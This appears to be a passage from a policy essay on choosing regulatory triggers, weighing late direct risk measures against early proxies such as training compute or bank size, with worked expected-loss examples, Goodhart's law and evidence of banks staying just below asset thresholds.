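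A simpler way to slow this process is to make companies wait before using a new model in their own research. Amodei announced such a rule for Anthropic on 30 November, in an essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

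Outsiders could verify a waiting period from dated records of when the company finished a model and when its researchers first used it. The restriction ends automatically after 14 days, so nobody has to judge whether the company has met a safety milestone. But if a company finished a new model every three months, the wait would cover only about 15% of the time, and researchers could keep using the previous model throughout.

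## When a proxy is a better trigger than the risk itself

Regulators should judge a trigger by the losses that result from using it, because its purpose is to determine whether a response starts. These losses include needless responses, missed disasters, and damage that a late response fails to prevent. Correlation with the danger is only part of what makes a good trigger, although critics of proxies such as pretraining loss and training compute usually object that they track the danger poorly. A variable that tracks it closely can still be a bad trigger if its readings arrive late, cost too much or come from a firm that gains by changing them.

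### A late measurement against an early proxy

Suppose one case in ten is heading for a disaster that would cost 100 units, and the response costs 10. A direct measure of the danger separates dangerous cases from safe ones by 2 standard deviations, but it is available so late that the response can avert only half the harm. A proxy separates them by only 1.5 standard deviations but is available early enough for the response to avert all of it. The direct measure's correlation with the danger is 0.51, and the proxy's is 0.41.

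Acting on the direct measure saves 50 in a dangerous case and costs 10, a net gain of 40. In a safe case it loses 10. Since safe cases are nine times as common, the regulator should act when the reading is at least this many times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one:

9 × 10 / 40 = 2.25

If readings follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, the alarm level is 1 + ½ ln 2.25, or 1.41. With the proxy, the net gain in a dangerous case is 90, so the required ratio is 9 × 10 / 90 = 1. The alarm level is then 0.75, halfway between the proxy's two means.

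| | Late direct measure | Early proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe cases with a false alarm | 8.0% | 22.7% |
| Dangerous cases missed | 27.6% | 22.7% |
| Loss from false alarms | 0.9 × 0.080 × 10 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.227 × 10 = 2.04 |
| Loss when the alarm is right | 0.1 × 0.724 × 60 = 4.34 | 0.1 × 0.773 × 10 = 0.77 |
| Loss from missed disasters | 0.1 × 0.276 × 100 = 2.76 | 0.1 × 0.227 × 100 = 2.27 |
| Expected loss per case | 7.8 | 5.1 |

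More than half of the direct measure's loss comes from disasters that it correctly identifies. Even a perfectly accurate measure that came just as late would have an expected loss of 0.1 × 60 = 6.0, which is still higher than the proxy's.

To find how weak the proxy can become, let d be its separation. With the level halfway between the means, false alarms and misses have the same rate, q = Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected loss is

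9q + (1 − q) + 10q = 1 + 18q

This equals 7.8 when q is about 0.38, which corresponds to a separation of about 0.62 and a correlation of only 0.18. At lower correlations, the late measure is better. The late measure would do as well as the original proxy if it were available early enough for the response to avert about 85% of the harm.

The same comparison can include other costs. The proxy would lose its advantage if each reading cost 2.7 more than a direct measurement. Measurement error lowers the separation, but averaging repeated readings can restore some of it. If all the scatter in the proxy came from the instrument, averaging two independent readings would raise the separation from 1.5 to 2.1. Averaging does not reduce scatter that comes from real differences between cases.

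A proxy can be harder for outsiders to check than the risk itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that outsiders can repeat tests of an AI model's risks, whereas checking its training compute may require access to the developer's computing records. A direct measure is usually the better choice when it is quick, inexpensive and repeatable. For example, the US limits lead in any accessible part of a children's product to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can measure the lead directly.

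### Goodhart's law

The example assumes that the proxy stays just as informative once the regulator starts acting on it. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. Later writers shortened this to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", now known as Goodhart's law.

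Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, one of which requires no manipulation. If a reading is the true danger plus random error, the highest readings tend to contain large errors, so the true danger in those cases is on average lower than the reading. If danger and error vary equally, a reading 3 units above average indicates a danger only 1.5 units above average. A regulator who calculates the alarm level from probabilities, as in the example, has already allowed for this.

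The relationship between a proxy and the risk may also fail at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its designers planned for. The regulator's own action may also break the link, as when someone uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and the windmills then change the wind. Finally, other people may change the reading for their own benefit. In a possibly legendary story from colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

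The damage depends partly on how wrong the proxy can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones hardly ever occur, and selecting for the measure does little harm. If huge errors are more common than huge true values, higher scores go with worse results among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that the first result still holds when the error depends on the goal. For a regulator, one loophole that can hide any amount of danger is therefore worse than many small inaccuracies, because the firms with the best readings may be the ones using it.

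### Rewarding the part that can be measured

A firm can weaken a proxy without falsifying anything, by moving effort to whatever the regulator measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the equivalent problem for employers. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Paying for the measured tasks draws attention away from the rest. A factory worker on piece rates may turn out more goods of lower quality, or neglect the machines. Critics of paying teachers by test scores argue that it draws effort away from teaching curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her classes the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

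Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even when some of the work is easy to measure. The case for rewarding the measurable task gets weaker as the worker's other tasks get harder to measure. Similarly, a heavy penalty for one safety reading can make a plant more dangerous if it draws maintenance staff away from equipment that has no gauge.

One of their remedies is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. A regulator could adapt this by enforcing measured limits strictly and having separate inspectors examine everything else. The inspectors should have no stake in the readings.

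Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that basing pay on something other than the employer's real objective generally fails to produce ideal incentives, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by its risk, which comes from noise, and its distortion, which is the difference between the actions that improve the measure and those that serve the objective. A bank's book capital has little noise but is badly distorted when managers record losses late. A proxy may correlate strongly with the danger in past data because nobody yet had a reason to exploit the distortion.

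### Banks that stay just below a size threshold

Regulators often use a bank's total assets as a proxy for the damage its failure would cause. The Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored* notes that this damage generally grows with size but that the cut-offs can be subjective. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests, capped their debit card fees, and placed them under a new consumer regulator.

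*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compared roughly five years before the Act with five years after it. Among quarterly reports of assets between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%. Banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets went on to spend the next four quarters above the threshold in 15% of cases before the Act and 7% after it. The analysts found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

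Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found clusters of banks just below $10 billion and also below $50 billion, where further duties began. They found none at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a liking for round numbers does not explain the pattern. They then used the clusters to estimate what the rules cost. A bank slightly above a threshold can either comply or shrink. If g is the natural logarithm of its preferred size divided by the threshold, shrinking costs it this fraction of its profits:

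1 − (1 + g)e^(−g)

For a bank with $10 billion in assets, the duties cost an estimated 0.41% of annual profits. Setting the formula equal to 0.0041 gives a g of about 0.094, so a bank that would otherwise have between $10 billion and about $11 billion in assets does better by shrinking. The largest of these banks gives up about 9% of its assets to avoid losing less than half a per cent of its profits. This is rational because profits change very little near a bank's most profitable size, which is also why even light duties can cause a lot of avoidance.

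In 2019, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed paper *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) found that fewer banks then clustered below $50 billion, and that banks grew past that level at roughly twice the previous rate. New clusters appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Several banks still grew past the new thresholds.

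Avoidance can hurt the people a rule is meant to help. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages US banks to lend in poorer areas, and after a 1995 reform, banks with more than $250 million in assets faced stricter requirements. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's research summary, *Strategically Staying Small* (2022), reports significant clustering of banks below that threshold from 1996 to 2004 and none from 1986 to 1993. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022) report that banks near the threshold slowed their growth and rejected more loan applications in the areas the Act was meant to help. Other banks did not make up for the lost lending.

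### Does the proxy cause the danger?

It matters less that people can avoid a trigger by lowering the proxy if the proxy itself causes the danger. The test is whether changing the proxy alone would change the danger. An operator who lowers a reactor's pressure to stay under a limit also makes the vessel less likely to break, so the limit reduces the danger. A limit on smoke near a detector doesn't, because someone can fan the smoke away while the fire keeps burning.

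Among the largest banks, size can itself be a cause of risk, because the failure of one can damage the whole financial system. Liberty Street Economics suggests that size-based rules might usefully discourage banks from growing that large. It cites Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax. This argument does not apply at $10 billion, where banks are not considered important to the whole system. It also does not apply to the Community Reinvestment Act, since a bank does not serve poorer areas better by staying small.

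Some proxies are only partial causes of the risk. More capital makes a bank safer, but hiding losses to report more capital does not. Less training compute makes an AI model less capable unless the developer finds better methods.

A variable that accompanies the danger without causing it can still be a good trigger if the response acts on the underlying cause. For example, hospital admissions can trigger restrictions, which reduce infections and so lower admissions. Turning more patients away would also lower admissions, but with no benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that even a sound intervention weakens the statistical link between the variable and the danger, because once the regulator holds their shared cause fixed, the remaining variation in the variable is only noise. Such a variable is safest when nobody can alter it for gain, as with an asteroid's brightness.

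### Combining several variables

A rule that sounds an alarm if either of two variables passes its level will miss fewer disasters and give more false alarms than a rule with one variable. A rule that requires both to pass does the reverse. Suppose the regulator has two proxies like the one in the example, each with a separation of 1.5 and independent errors:

| Rule | Alarm level for each proxy | False alarms | Misses | Expected loss |
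|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 5.1 |
| Either, with the same level | 0.75 | 40% | 5% | 5.1 |
| Both, with the same level | 0.75 | 5% | 40% | 5.1 |
| Either, with a higher level | 1.27 | 19% | 17% | 4.2 |
| Both, with a lower level | 0.23 | 17% | 19% | 4.2 |
| Sum of the two readings | 1.5 for the sum | 14% | 14% | 3.6 |

In this example, adding a second variable without changing the levels gains nothing. The exact tie comes from the chosen costs. At the old levels, the "either" rule would be better if disasters were more expensive, and the "both" rule would be better if the response were more expensive. Adding the readings together works best because the sum reflects how high each reading is, as well as whether it has passed a level. If the two proxies always made the same errors, the second would add nothing under any of these rules.

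"Either" rules are also preferable because they are harder to manipulate. A firm has to keep every reading below its level to escape an "either" rule, but only one to escape a "both" rule. US bank capital rules are "either" rules, since a bank drops a category if any of its ratios is too low. California's requirement for AI developers to publish a safety framework is a "both" rule, so a developer can escape it by keeping its revenue low.

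A regulator can also use a cheap proxy to choose which cases get an expensive direct test. Suppose an accurate test costs 5 per case and gives its result in time to avert all the harm. Testing every case and responding only to the dangerous ones costs 6.0 per case on average, more than relying on the proxy alone. If the regulator tests only the cases with a proxy reading above 0.33, about 42% of the total, the average cost falls to 4.2.

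The proxy level that triggers a test is lower than the 0.75 that triggers a response on the proxy alone, because a false alarm now costs 5 instead of 10. Regulators who add a direct test to an existing rule should therefore usually lower the proxy's level too. Even at the lower level, the proxy misses 12% of dangerous cases, which account for more than a quarter of the remaining cost.

### Proxies that stop working unnoticed

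The best argument against proxies is that they can lose their validity without anyone noticing. Suppose a regulator oversees 200 firms, and each year one firm in 1,000 heads for disaster, which works out to one firm every five years. If the proxy misses 23% of these firms, a miss occurs about once in 22 years. If the proxy worsens and misses half, a miss occurs about once in ten years. Misses are so rare in both cases that an official could spend a whole career at the agency without being able to tell that the proxy had worsened.

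By then the agency may care more about the reading than about the danger. *goodharts law* (2018), a blog post on the history of the idea, observes that authorities who set a target often want to show that firms are meeting it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. Public debate can also focus on the measure rather than the danger. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that bank associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise its size thresholds in line with growth and inflation since 2019, and to index them automatically in future. The request has some merit, because inflation pushes banks over a fixed level without making them riskier. But indexing adjusts only the level, so regulators can do it without asking whether size is still the right variable.

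These are good reasons to test proxies on a schedule, though not to abandon them. The regulator can take a random sample of cases below the alarm level and examine them directly. In the example with one dangerous case in ten, a sample of 200 should contain about 6 dangerous cases. If the proxy's separation had fallen from 1.5 to 0.62 with the alarm level unchanged, the sample should contain about 15. The regulator can also check whether readings have begun to cluster just below the level, as bank assets did at $10 billion. This check takes little extra work because the regulator already has the readings.

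When dangerous cases are much rarer, a random sample will probably contain none. The regulator then has to test the links between the proxy and the danger separately, as nuclear technicians do when they recalibrate a pressure sensor. These tests give weaker assurance when the final links rest on a model, as they do for core damage frequency.

The time between reviews should depend on how fast the proxy is becoming less useful. If the alarm level stays at 0.75, the proxy becomes worse than the late direct measure once its separation falls below about 0.67. At a loss of 0.2 a year, that would take about four years, so if a review takes a year, the regulator should start it within three years. Training compute probably needs more frequent reviews than reactor pressure, because AI methods change much faster than the strength of steel.

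An expiry date would make it harder to skip the review, and some bank thresholds already have one. PRIA's *Banks Get New Size Labels Under Inflation-Boosted CRA Thresholds* (2026) reports that the Community Reinvestment Act's current definition of a small bank, one with assets below $1.649 billion, applies only until the end of 2026. PRIA's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* describes a limit on the size of financial firms that runs until 30 June 2027. In both cases, the regulator updates a number. A stronger rule would make the proxy itself expire unless the regulator published evidence that it still separated dangerous cases from safe ones.

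A regulator might miss the deadline and let the protection lapse, which firms might welcome and even lobby for. The law could avoid this by making the exemption expire instead. If the review were late, firms below the level would have to take the direct test until the regulator finished the review. That would temporarily raise the average cost in the example from 4.2 to 6.0 per case, and give the firms a reason to want the review done on time.
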